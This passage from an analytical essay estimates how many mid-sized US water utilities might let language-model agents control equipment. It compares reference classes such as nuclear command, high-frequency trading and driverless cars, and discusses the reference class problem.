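Governments, by contrast, have been unwilling to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States said in its 2022 policy review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to a president's decision to use them, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control that decision. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to order retaliation if the leadership was dead, by most accounts left the final step to officers in a bunker. Speed would have been valuable here too, but the possible loss was too large and nobody could test the system under real conditions.

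Trading firms handed control to software fastest. By 2010, high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made up half or more of American share volume by most estimates. In 2012 a faulty software update at Knight Capital cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators had already begun to require automatic limits on orders, and firms did not go back to approving each trade by hand. MIRI's trading example describes this industry accurately, but trading is also the industry where speed is most profitable and where most of the damage from a failure falls on the firm itself.

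Driverless cars are the closest match in one respect, because a learned system acts on the physical world among people who never agreed to it. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. California suspended the permits of a rival, Cruise, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner later stopped funding the service. At the end of 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 cars in a country with roughly 290 million vehicles.

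The table shows how the estimate changes depending on which class supplies the probability of no approval. The other three steps stay at their midpoints, which multiply to 0.27. The probabilities are judgements based on the histories above.

| Reference class | Chance of no approval | Share of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Driverless cars | 0.2 | 5% |
| Midpoint used earlier | 0.5 | 14% |
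| Flight control or trading | 0.9 | 25% |

The choice of reference class for a single step changes the estimate by a factor of about 90. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn gave an early example in the nineteenth century, in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should live there.

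Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's patient, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if there were reliable figures for them. The narrowest class here is water utilities that have given language-model agents write access, but few if any cases are documented. A wider class of all industrial AI would include companies that publicise only their successes. Including all automation would add millions of programmable logic controllers, which are too different from agents to be a useful comparison.

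The driverless cars also show that choosing a reference class isn't enough to determine the base rate, which also depends on the denominator. Self-driving cars are a tiny share of all vehicles but make up the whole fleet of Waymo's public service in Phoenix. The 0.2 in the table is a compromise between these two measures, and someone else could defend 0.05 or 0.6.

A better approach is to choose a class for each step, according to what decides that step. Control systems are clearly right for the path, at about 0.98. Recent adoption of AI tools is a fair guide to placement, and the midpoint of 0.7 seems reasonable. For write access, the water screens and the official advice both favour read-only use, while remote maintenance favours more, which suggests about 0.3. For approval, coding agents give a little over 0.4. The narrow industrial AIs suggest more, but their owners had time to test them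 before letting go, and a utility that starts in 2029 will not. A value of 0.45 allows for both. The result is

0.98 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.45 ≈ 0.09

or about 50 of the 570 mid-sized utilities, many of them probably through agents that no manager approved.

New evidence could change these estimates substantially. According to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*, an industry group plans to publish a guide in January 2027 to where agents have worked in the water sector and where to avoid them. Documented cases of agents controlling pumps would raise the write-access estimate. If a state approved an agent for an unstaffed plant, the estimates for both write access and approval should rise, and other states using the same standards might well follow.
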